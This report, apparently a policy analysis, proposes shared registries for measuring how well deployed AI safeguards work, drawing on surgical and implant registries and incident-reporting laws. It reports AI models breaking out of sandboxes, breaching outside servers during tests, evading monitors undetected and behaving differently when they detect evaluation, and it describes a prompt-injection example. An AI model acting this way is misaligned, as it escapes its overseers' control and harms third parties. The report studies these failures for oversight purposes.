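# Shared Registries for Tracking Whether Deployed AI Safeguards Work

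## What a registry of AI safeguards would be

Companies that deploy artificial intelligence (AI) use safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. For example, a filter may block a dangerous request, or an employee may have to approve a payment before an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) can send it. Each company can see how its own safeguards perform, to the extent that it checks, but learns little about other companies' safeguards. A registry of AI safeguards would pool these results. Many organisations would record the same facts in the same way, including how often a safeguard could have acted and how often it failed, and would see how their results compare with their peers'. Hospitals already share patient outcomes similarly through clinical registries.

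It is unclear whether AI companies could do the same, and whether the pooled data would show which safeguards work. Much depends on what counts as a failure, who notices it, and why a company would give evidence of its failures to a body that serves its rivals.

### Safeguards and the organisations that run them

Four kinds of safeguard matter most while an AI system is in use. A content filter checks what goes into the system or comes out of it. A filter on a retailer's chatbot, for instance, may block a request for help making a weapon. A monitor watches the system at work and raises an alarm. In one common arrangement, a second AI model reads a coding agent's actions and alerts an engineer when the agent tries to open a file of passwords. A permission limit restricts what the system can do, so that an office assistant can read a calendar but cannot delete appointments. A human approval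 step makes the system wait for a person's consent, as when a clerk confirms each refund that an AI customer-service agent proposes.

All four have known weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning can be unreliable. Sandboxing, a strict permission limit that stops an agent from acting directly on the outside world, also stops it from doing some of the work its owner wants. Human approval is slow and prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without much scrutiny.

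Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and Bengio and colleagues class this training as a safeguard. It is harder to track than a filter, because a filter can log the requests it blocks, while a refusal looks much like any other answer.

No single safeguard is reliable, so companies stack them, a strategy known as defence-in-depth. This means a safeguard can fail without anyone coming to harm. Suppose a filter lets through a fraudulent instruction, the agent proposes a refund, and the clerk refuses it. The filter has failed, but there has been no incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a set limit. A list of incidents would omit this near miss, though anyone trying to find out whether the filter works would want it recorded.

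Different organisations may also be responsible for the clerk, the filter and the model. A developer builds an AI model, and a deployer puts an AI system to use. If a bank builds a customer assistant on a model from OpenAI, the bank is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer. OpenAI is also a deployer when it serves its own model to the public through ChatGPT. In the bank's case, the developer may run the content filter while the bank sets the permissions and employs the clerk, and neither sees the whole chain. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues point out that limited information sharing between companies along the AI supply chain makes it hard to tell which risks are the most likely or the most serious.

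### The four parts of a registry

In this report, a registry continuously collects the same data from many organisations for a stated purpose. The data cover exposures as well as outcomes. An exposure is one occasion on which a safeguard could have acted, such as one request to a chatbot or one task given to an agent.

A registry enrols organisations, which establishes who is supposed to report. If one company sends no data for three months, the gap is visible. In an open scheme, where anyone can choose whether to report, a company that sends nothing could have had no failures or could never have looked for them.

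The members fill in a common record so that their results can be compared. If one company logs a filter failure only when a customer complains, and another logs every harmful reply its reviewers find in a weekly sample, nobody can usefully compare their totals, even if both companies are honest.

A registry of AI safeguards would count exposures as well as failures. It would also need to count false blocks, the exposures in which a safeguard stopped something legitimate. A filter that blocks every request never misses a harmful one, but no business could use it.

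Finally, results go back to the members. An independent body, the steward, holds, checks and analyses the pooled data, then sends each company its own figures alongside the group's. Without these results, companies would be collecting data only for other people's research.

### Ten failures out of how many?

A registry differs from an incident database mainly because it counts exposures as well as failures. Suppose two companies each record ten filter failures in a month. The first handled 10,000 requests, so its filter failed once in every 1,000. The second handled 10 million, so its filter failed once in every million. A database containing only the failures would show identical records for both companies, although the first company's failure rate is a thousand times the second's. Calculating those rates requires dividing failures by exposures, and an incident database usually records only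 the failures.

Even a correct total of exposures can mislead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2,000 of the first company's 10,000 requests were harmful because its service attracts abuse, while only 20 of the second company's 10 million were. The first filter then missed 10 of 2,000 harmful requests, or 0.5%, and the second missed 10 of 20, or 50%. The second company has a far lower failure rate per request but a much worse filter. A useful record therefore has to describe the exposures as well as count them, which is difficult because a company whose filter misses harmful requests may not know how many it received.

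The choice of denominator can change a rate substantially, as counts from one investigation show. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first stage flagged, and the search found the same four cases and no others of similar or worse severity.

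Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second rate is lower mainly because the wider search included many transcripts that showed no sign of internet access, and so gave no opportunity for this kind of incident. Neither rate measures how well a safeguard works, because Anthropic ran the tests without the cyber safeguards it ships with its released models. But members of a safeguard registry would also have to choose which transcripts to count, and if they chose differently, their rates would not be comparable.

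A benchmark, a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, does have a denominator. But its author picked the tasks, and they may not resemble what a given deployer's users ask for.

A model registry is different from a registry of safeguards. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments keep a central database of the most capable models and require developers to enter each one before release. Each entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, the results of the developer's own tests, and a summary of how the developer monitors it after deployment. Developers would confirm or update the entry twice a year. The aim is to let governments see which models exist and enforce rules on them. An official could learn from an entry that a model has a monitor, but not how often the monitor missed something, because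 each entry describes a model rather than an exposure. The two kinds of registry could still be useful to each other, because anyone comparing safeguards needs to know which model each one was guarding.

### Why tests before release do not settle it

Developers test their models and safeguards before release, often at great length, so it is fair to ask why data from use is needed too. One advantage of testing is that the tester knows which requests were attacks and can count exactly how many got through, which a deployer can rarely do with live traffic.

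Testing a safeguard cannot show what attacks it will face once deployed. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) collected developers' own figures on prompt injection, an attack that feeds a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time, which would be a little under 7% per try if every try had the same independent chance of success. To turn this into an expected number of failures, a deployer would need to know how many such attempts its own system faces and how skilled the attackers are. Both will differ between a tutoring service and a bank, and both change over time as attackers devise methods that no earlier test included.

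Tests usually don't cover the deployer's role either. A developer can measure how often its filter catches an attack, but not how carefully a bank clerk reads the two-hundredth refund request of the day. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

Models that can tell a test from real use widen the gap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines new models before release and published results on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, describing these findings in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The outlet also reports that OpenAI found in its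 own tests that its agents write down noticeably less of their reasoning once they learn that they are being monitored.

The 96% is easy to over-read because it comes from one test of one model, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would have. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that a judge model found that awareness of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little idea of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This matters for safeguards because, if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, a monitor that looks adequate in testing will face a harder task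 in use.

AISI also tested a monitor directly by asking models to break out of simulated sandboxes while the monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models, as 凤凰网科技 reported. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. If the model made an attempt in every remaining run, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure helps show how good the monitor is, while the 16% figure helps show how often the model and monitor together let an escape through. Neither gives the rate at which a deployer should expect escapes, because the researchers asked for them and used a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

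Test results also go out of date, because a monitor that did well against last year's model may do worse against this year's, even if the monitor hasn't changed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

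### What is known about safeguards in use

There is not much published evidence from live systems. Bengio and colleagues list the limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across diverse real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers, and find that developers "vary widely in how much information they share" about their safeguards and monitoring. They add that better access to data on how people deploy and use models would help. Their review covers research published before December 2025, but the evidence had not improved much a year later. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), on monitoring, describes many techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as poorly understood.

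Secrecy only partly explains the gaps. In the 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues attribute them partly to the pace of development, which makes it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them. A registry would be a way to collect such data, but the same pace would also hinder it. By the time its members had logged enough failures to compare two filters, they might have replaced both filters and the underlying models.

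It is unclear whether anyone had set up a general registry of this kind by December 2026. Bengio and colleagues do not include one in their list of practices that organisations use to govern AI risk. The list includes incident reporting, transparency reports and risk registers, which list risks with an owner and a plan for each. They also mention the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a channel through which companies can share information. But their list is a year old and gives only examples, so the absence of a registry from it is weak evidence that none exists. They could easily have missed a private arrangement among a few companies.

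## How clinical registries and practice networks work, and whether they improve care

Clinical registries have existed for decades, with mixed results. Some have exposed dangers in products that no single hospital could have detected. The evidence that joining a registry makes a hospital safer is much weaker. Both results matter for AI because a registry of safeguards could be used to find bad safeguards, help its members improve, or both.

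### From the operating room to the report

The American College of Surgeons runs the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), which tracks what happens to patients after major operations. The programme grew out of one that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed in the 1990s. According to the College's *User Guide for the 2024 ACS NSQIP Participant Use Data File (PUF)* (2025), the 2024 file holds 963,565 cases from 656 sites, down from a peak of 722 sites in 2018.

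A hospital that joins the registry pays an annual fee, appoints a surgeon to lead the work and hires a surgical clinical reviewer, preferably a nurse, to collect the data. The American College of Surgeons' *Hospital Participation Requirements for ACS NSQIP* requires the hospital to dedicate the reviewer to the registry and give them access to its medical records. Surgeons therefore do not collect the data on their own patients, although the reviewer still works for their hospital.

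A large hospital performs more operations than one reviewer can follow. Cook County Health (2024), a public health system in Illinois, reports an average of 250 every eight days. The American College of Surgeons' *Frequently Asked Questions about ACS NSQIP* sets a full-time reviewer's load at about 40 cases in that time, or 1,680 a year, while hospitals with fewer operations record all the eligible ones. Most large hospitals enter the first 40 eligible operations of each eight-day cycle, to stop reviewers from picking favourable cases. The cycle lasts eight days so that each one starts a day later in the week than the last, which over time makes an operation on a Friday as likely to enter the sample as one on a Monday.

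Other rules define what counts as a case. The registry excludes transplants and patients under 18, and it accepts at most three of certain common operations, such as hernia repairs, per cycle. If a patient returns to the operating room because of a complication, the second operation does not count as a new case. A safeguard registry would need a similar rule to determine whether an AI agent that retries a blocked action 20 times counts as one exposure or 20.

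For each case, the reviewer records more than 150 items covering the patient's health before the operation, the operation itself, and any death or complication in the following 30 days. Many complications appear after the patient has gone home, so the reviewer writes to patients, calls them, and searches public death records.

The college then audits a selection of hospitals by reviewing patients' charts again. It chooses some charts at random and others because they look suspicious, such as those of patients with five or more risk factors and no recorded complication. Auditors also check operating room logs to see whether the hospital sampled correctly. They have disagreed with the original reviewers on about 2% of items overall. A hospital whose disagreement rate exceeds 5% gets no comparison score in the next report.

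An overall rate of 2% can hide much more disagreement in an important field. *Inter-rater reliability of ACS-NSQIP colorectal procedure coding in Canada* reports a test in which 44 of the country's 150 NSQIP reviewers assigned procedure codes to simulated reports of bowel operations. As a group, they chose three to six different codes for each case, and agreement ranged from 7% to 62%. The choice of code could change the predicted risk of a serious complication by as much as 13.7 percentage points. Fewer than a third of the reviewers responded, and real charts may be easier to code. Even so, these reviewers had certification and a shared manual, both of which AI companies lack.

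Twice a year each hospital receives a report showing its numbers of cases, deaths and complications, the numbers a model predicts from its patients' health, and its rank among the members. A hospital with 12 deaths where the model predicted ten has an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.2. The college does not identify hospitals to one another. Researchers at member hospitals can request the pooled data, which omits hospital names, locations and exact dates.

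The NSQIP user guide warns that the programme does not record preventive measures, so its data can understate the risk of a complication that hospitals routinely guard against. For example, if surgeons give every high-risk patient a drug against blood clots, those patients may appear to be at lower risk than they are. NSQIP can therefore show that a hospital has few clots, but not why. A registry for AI safeguards would have to record the preventive measures, because those are what it would be set up to evaluate.

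### Networks that change their question

A registry collects the same data year after year, while a practice-based research network suits questions that need an answer only once. In these networks, ordinary clinics, often family doctors' practices, agree on a question and gather the data as they treat their usual patients.

Suppose 40 practices in a network want to know how often patients with a sore throat come back sicker after going home without antibiotics. For three months, each doctor fills in a short form at every sore-throat visit, and two weeks later the practice checks who has returned. A coordinating office combines the forms and sends the results to the practices. The study then ends, and the network takes up another question.

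A practice network that has moved on to another question will not notice a product that begins to fail in its fourth year. But it can ask for details that nobody would agree to record indefinitely, and its members have more reason to fill in the form carefully because they chose the question. Deployers could use both methods, for example by reporting filter failures to a registry every month and spending a single month timing how long their clerks look at each refund before approving it.

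### The hip implant that registries caught

Joint registries record hip and knee replacements and whether the patient later needs a revision, an operation to replace or repair the implant. Their best-known success concerns metal-on-metal hips, which manufacturers had developed to last longer than other designs. In 2003 DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced one called the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR). In some patients the metal surfaces wore against each other and shed tiny particles, which can inflame the surrounding tissue.

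*Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the first registry report of high ASR revision rates to 2007, in Australia. The Australian registry reported them again in 2008, and the UK's National Joint Registry followed in 2009. By the time of the recall in August 2010, about 93,000 patients worldwide had received the implant, according to *Living with a recalled implant*.

*Assessment of Patients with a DePuy ASR Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacement* cites Australian data in which the resurfacing version of the ASR, which caps the top of the thigh bone, had a five-year revision rate of 10.9%, against 4% for all other resurfacing implants. A surgeon who had fitted 20 of them would expect about two revisions instead of one, and could easily attribute the extra one to bad luck. Among 1,000 patients, the expected numbers are 109 and 40, a difference that is hard to explain by chance.

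It also helped that hospitals could not stay out unnoticed. *Outcome of primary resurfacing hip replacement* reports that every Australian hospital performing joint replacements contributes data, and that checks against separate health department records show almost no hip operations are missing. In the UK, reporting is mandatory and takes place at the time of surgery, according to *Factors associated with implant survival following total hip replacement surgery*. The remedy was also obvious once the registries had identified the implant, since surgeons could use a different one.

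Even so, the warning came late. When the University of Bristol (2012) announced an analysis of the UK registry's data, it noted that the evidence on metal-on-metal hips took four to five years to accumulate. By then more than 500,000 patients in the United States and 40,000 in the UK had these hips, which carried a higher risk of failure. Revision rates also miss some failures. Blood tests later showed that an ASR could be failing without causing pain, and patients who feel no pain have little reason to ask for another operation.

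Many device registries could not repeat this success. *Medical Devices and Real-World Data* (Alcalde-Herraiz and Prieto-Alhambra, 2026) discusses a systematic review by Hoogervorst and colleagues, which found that European heart and orthopaedic registries followed patients for different lengths of time and defined outcomes inconsistently, and that most published too little about their methods. International regulators want a registry to capture at least 95% of patients or procedures before they rely on it, but the European registries either fell short of that or did not report their coverage. Separate registries for each country or sector are therefore not enough if their data cannot be combined.

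### Does joining make a hospital safer?

The American College of Surgeons states in a brochure that the average NSQIP hospital each year prevents 250 to 500 complications and saves 12 to 36 lives.

The first range closely matches an estimate by Hall, Hamilton and colleagues (2009) in *Does Surgical Quality Improve in the American College of Surgeons*. They calculated that 183 member hospitals avoided about 9,598 complications in 2007, or 52 each. They added that the true number might be five to ten times as large, or 260 to 520 per hospital, because hospitals record only a sample of their operations.

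The estimate depends on comparing members with their own past. Between 2006 and 2007, 66% of the 118 hospitals with data for both years improved their observed-to-expected ratio for deaths, and 82% improved it for complications. Cohen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Improved surgical outcomes for ACS NSQIP hospitals over time*, followed members for up to eight years. They estimated that among hospitals that had belonged for at least three years, deaths fell by 0.8% and complications by 3.1% from one year to the next. Clifford Ko, a co-author of both papers, was a director at the college.

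Before-and-after gains like these can occur without any help from the registry. One reason is regression to the mean. Suppose a hospital whose long-run infection rate is 5% has an unlucky year and records 8%. Next year's rate will probably be closer to 5% even if nobody changes anything. A hospital that joins a registry or starts a campaign after a bad year will therefore tend to see an improvement, and may wrongly credit the registry or the campaign for it.

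Hall and colleagues found that the hospitals with the worst starting ratios improved the most, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths and 0.65 for complications. Luck could produce much of this pattern even if no hospital had learned from its results. Improvement is the starting ratio minus the later one, so bad luck at the start raises both the starting ratio and the improvement. If the ratios were pure chance, with no relation between years and the same spread in both, the correlation would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The correlation for deaths is higher, which suggests that hospitals' ratios also moved closer together. Weaker hospitals may have been catching up, or larger samples may have made the later ratios less noisy.

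Much of the favourable evidence on other registries has the same weakness. Hoque, Kumari and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of clinical registries on quality of patient care and clinical outcomes*, searched for studies that measured the effect of a registry as an intervention. They found only 17. Sixteen reported benefits, but 11 used a before-and-after design, and just two were randomised trials.

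Surgery may also have been getting safer everywhere. The Hospitalist's *Hospital participation in surgical quality program results in minimal improvements* describes two studies, published in JAMA in February 2015, that tested this by comparing members with non-members. Osborne and colleagues matched 263 NSQIP hospitals with 526 similar hospitals outside the programme and followed older patients having 11 kinds of high-risk surgery. Over ten years, deaths within 30 days fell from 4.6% to 4.2% at member hospitals and from 4.9% to 4.6% at the others. Non-members improved almost as much, so an observer looking only at members could have wrongly credited NSQIP with the whole improvement. After further adjustment, joining had no statistically significant effect on deaths, serious complications, repeat operations or readmissions.

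Etzioni and colleagues examined 345,357 hospital stays at 113 academic hospitals, 39% of which belonged to NSQIP. The Mayo Clinic's *Surgical Metrics Do Not Provide a Clear Path to Improvement* reports their finding that outcomes improved significantly at both member and non-member hospitals between 2009 and 2013, and that membership made no detectable difference to the trend.

These studies do not rule out a small benefit, but a large effect on deaths is much harder to reconcile with the data. Osborne and colleagues estimated that deaths were 4% lower, in relative terms, three years after a hospital joined, with a 95% confidence interval from 11% lower to 3% higher. The decline that Cohen and colleagues reported comes to about 2.4% over three years, well within that interval.

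The college objected that both studies relied on claims data, the records that hospitals compile for billing. The objection is reasonable for complications. Medical Xpress (2015) cites a comparison in which claims data identified only 27% of the surgical infections they should have, and errors on that scale could hide a real improvement. The objection is much weaker for deaths, which are harder to miss or misclassify, and the studies found no significant effect on deaths either.

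Osborne and colleagues suggested that some hospitals may have done nothing with their reports or tried remedies that did not work. Donald Berwick, a specialist in healthcare improvement, argued in an accompanying editorial that hospitals need feedback but that it is not enough, because many lack the skills to act on it.

Other evidence gives that explanation some support. *Change in Adverse Events After Enrollment in the National Surgical Quality Improvement Program* (Montroy, Breau and colleagues, 2016) combined 11 before-and-after studies covering 35 institutions. Superficial wound infections fell by 19% where hospitals only monitored their NSQIP reports, and by 45% where they also adopted specific measures against infection, such as keeping patients warm and changing how they gave antibiotics. The real difference is probably smaller, because hospitals tend to launch such programmes after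 bad results and to publish the ones that succeed.

A Swedish project made a better comparison, between six surgical centres with high rates of bleeding after tonsil operations and control centres that started with similar rates. The six used a national register to track the bleeding and changed their surgical techniques. *Reducing post-tonsillectomy haemorrhage rates through a quality improvement project* reports that bleeding fell at the six centres, and attributes the decrease mainly to the project. However, the six had volunteered and may have been keener to change than the controls.

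Organised improvement efforts can fail too. *The German Quality Network Sepsis* found that hospitals in a network formed to reduce deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did no better than the national trend.

The strongest evidence on feedback comes from randomised trials. *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covers 292 trials in which health professionals learned how their work compared with a standard. The median increase in the share of cases handled as recommended was 2.7 percentage points, and an average that gave larger studies more weight was 6.2 points. Most trials measured what doctors did, such as which drugs they prescribed, so the gain in patients' health could be smaller.

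In the review, feedback also worked better when it compared people with top performers and came with a plan of action. Comparison with the average of all peers made no significant difference, and NSQIP's main score compares each hospital with an average hospital. Instead of telling a company that its filter is slightly worse than average, a safeguard registry might therefore do more good by telling it what the members with the fewest failures do differently. These findings are tentative because they come mostly from comparisons between trials that differed in other ways.

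### What publishing the results could change

NSQIP keeps each hospital's results private. Publishing them would put more pressure on poor performers, but surgeons could improve their figures by turning away the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 ordinary patients with a 2% risk of death each and ten very sick patients with a 20% risk each. The surgeon should expect four deaths in 110 operations, or 3.6%. Refusing the ten sick patients would cut the expected rate to 2% without making any operation safer, and those patients may lose their best treatment option.

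New York's publication of death rates after heart bypass surgery is the usual example in debates about whether public reporting leads surgeons to avoid high-risk patients. Adjusting the rates for patients' health should weaken the incentive to avoid them, but only if surgeons trust the adjustment to capture everything that makes a patient risky. Publication could also help by steering difficult cases to the hospitals that handle them best, so its overall effect is hard to predict.

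AI companies could improve their figures even more easily. A deployer worried about its published failure rate could block every question about computer security, including those from people trying to protect their own systems. Its recorded failures would fall, but its false blocks would rise. If it closed those people's accounts instead, the false blocks would disappear from the record as well.

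### Would medicine's advantages carry over to AI?

Joint replacement registries could collect data on the same implant for years. An AI company can change its filter overnight and the model behind it within months, so each record would need to name the exact version of both. An AI registry would, however, have more data to work with. For example, a hypothetical service that handles ten million requests a day and detects one filter failure per million would record 100 failures in ten days, enough to spot a bad update quickly. Rare and serious failures, such as the four cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic found, would accumulate far too slowly for that.

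Surgical cases are also easy to identify, because each operation has a date and a patient and appears in the operating room log. AI systems keep logs too, often more detailed ones, but these don't show which requests were harmful. Following up is even harder, because a chatbot company rarely learns what a user did with an answer, while a surgical reviewer can telephone a patient after 30 days.

Outcomes such as death or a second operation are the easiest to agree on, but even surgeons don't agree on how to count every outcome. *Surgical site infection metrics* contrasts NSQIP with the surveillance network of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which follows patients for 30 or 90 days depending on the operation. An infection on day 60 can therefore count in the CDC network but not in NSQIP. AI companies could probably agree on whether an agent deleted a file without permission,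 but it would be much harder for them to agree on whether an answer about chemistry was dangerous.

The registries also drew on professional norms. NSQIP belongs to a surgeons' organisation, and a surgeon at each hospital champions it. No profession has comparable authority over the people who run AI filters and monitors. Hospitals compete for patients, as AI companies do for customers, yet many have paid a fee to join, which suggests that rivalry need not prevent sharing. But joint-replacement registries achieved nearly complete coverage with every hospital taking part, and reporting in the UK is compulsory.

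The largest difference is that people try to make AI safeguards fail, and nobody does this to hip implants. An implant's revision rate among past patients is a reasonable guide to how it will do in the next similar patient. A filter's record reflects the attackers who have tried it so far, and they can change their methods or move to the product with the weakest filter, which published rankings might help them find. But a filter can also block legitimate questions, or a clerk approve refunds too hastily, without any attacker. Medicine's methods would probably transfer best to failures of this kind, which, like wound infections, can happen without anyone intending them.

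## What existing AI reporting schemes and medical AI registries collect

AI developers already have to report some incidents to governments, and technology companies have proposed an exchange for reporting others. Radiologists have a registry that tracks AI software in everyday use. If any of these schemes collected what a safeguard registry needs, companies could extend it instead of building a new one. Whether a scheme is suitable depends on who reports, what triggers a report, whether anyone counts exposures, whether the safeguards in place are recorded, and who checks the records.

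What each scheme collects depends partly on its purpose. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body about an event that meets some threshold. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. An emergency office needs to hear quickly about a dangerous event but has little use for a count of the days without one. A safeguard registry needs that count, so it is closer to information sharing, whereas current laws mostly require incident reports.

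### What the law requires companies to report

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sandbox during an internal test of their hacking ability. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), the models used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is doubtful that any law required OpenAI to report the incident, even though a safeguard had failed and another company's servers had been breached.

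California's SB 53 makes developers of the most advanced models report a "critical safety incident". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four events that qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
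- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

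The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so only the rule on deception could plausibly have applied. For it to apply, the models would have had to deceive OpenAI, not just break into Hugging Face, and their behaviour would have had to point towards a catastrophe. Californian officials said the event did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI.

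New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will not change this. An earlier version tied reporting to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to a billion dollars of damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the final version adopts California's definition instead. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that the New York law and a similar one in Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027 and shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. They judge that no AI breakout up to the end of November 2026 had clearly met the definition the three states share.

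The European Union's AI Act uses a wider definition that still depends mainly on harm. A "serious incident" involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets a reporting deadline of two days for infrastructure disruption, ten days for a death and 15 days for the rest. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

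OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, and that it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in at all. The break-in arguably fits none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The investigation may therefore have begun with a report that OpenAI was not legally required to make.

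Where the duty is unclear, companies choose their own timing. Fischer and Presta describe two other cases from 2026. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI has since apologised for its handling of the Australian breach and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

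A lower threshold would bring in more of these events but would not settle how to count them. METR, an outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. An official could reasonably count that as one incident, but a registry that treats each agent's task as an exposure would record about 700 failures. It would also need the number of agents that took part in the test and stayed within bounds. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is still an open problem when one AI incident ends and the next begins, and whether a recurring failure counts once or many times.

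### What GovAI would change

GovAI argues that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already have reporting laws. Its brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. Two would expand reporting requirements to cover near misses and incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data, and investigators would need a more reliable way to trace an action to the agent that took it. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious events. Developers would have to plan repairs, officials would check that they made them, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. Governments would also pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and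 candidly.

These changes would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an evaluation, and would have made an outside investigation compulsory if officials judged the break-in serious enough. They would also give a safeguard registry much more information about why safeguards fail. But none of the seven calls for developers to count exposures.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that extending mandatory reporting to near misses could burden both companies and authorities, especially if officials read every report. In an invented example, a bank's clerks turn down 50 fraudulent refunds a day that an AI agent has proposed. If the bank had to report each one, officials would soon stop reading the reports. A registry could instead record the day's events in a single line of data: 4,000 refunds proposed, 60 of them fraudulent, and 50 of those stopped by clerks. The bank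 would know about the other ten only if it checked the refunds that the clerks had approved. Separate reports suit rare events that deserve an investigation, while counts make it easier to learn from frequent, minor failures.

### Federal definitions of a control incident and a near miss

In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The document contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, and notes that some may also suit deployers. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed cybersecurity guidance the federal government has issued on securing the sandboxes where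 developers test models.

The agencies use "super intelligence" (SI) for what most people would call advanced AI. By their definition, an SI control incident happens when an agent undermines its operator's rules or protections through "significant uninstructed actions". The definition covers development, evaluation and use, and an event can qualify even if it harms nobody and its effects stay inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in would very likely qualify if nobody had told the models to attack the platform. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

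This definition is much closer than any of the legal ones to what a safeguard registry would record, because it covers the failure of a control rather than the resulting damage. But it leaves out many safeguard failures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, and the agencies give prompt injection as an example of an attacker's instruction. Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling a shopping agent to send its user's money to a stranger, and the agent obeys. The filter meant to catch such text has failed, but this is not a control incident because prompt injection is the main cause. The exclusion makes sense for agencies that want to study agents that misbehave on their own. A registry that adopted the definition unchanged would collect little information about the filters that companies install against attackers.

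The wording also leaves much to judgement. If an agent opens a folder outside its task, one company may consider that significant while another considers it harmless. The agencies advise each organisation to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave work on a scoring system for later. Until that system exists, two companies could both follow the document and still produce totals that aren't comparable.

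Some of the practices would still generate useful data. The agencies advise organisations to attack their own controls before relying on them, validate their monitors, preserve evidence and work with independent auditors. A company that did this would know a good deal about how often its monitor misses something. The practices include notifying the government and sharing information publicly after an incident, but the company would have no common place to send its results. Fischer and Presta report that six large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have also signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The audits could supply checked data if the companies agreed to pool it.

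On 2 November 2026 NIST announced a report on its May workshop, which drew more than 400 participants. The announcement, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and dividing responsibility more clearly among developers, deployers and users as areas for future work.

### The proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange

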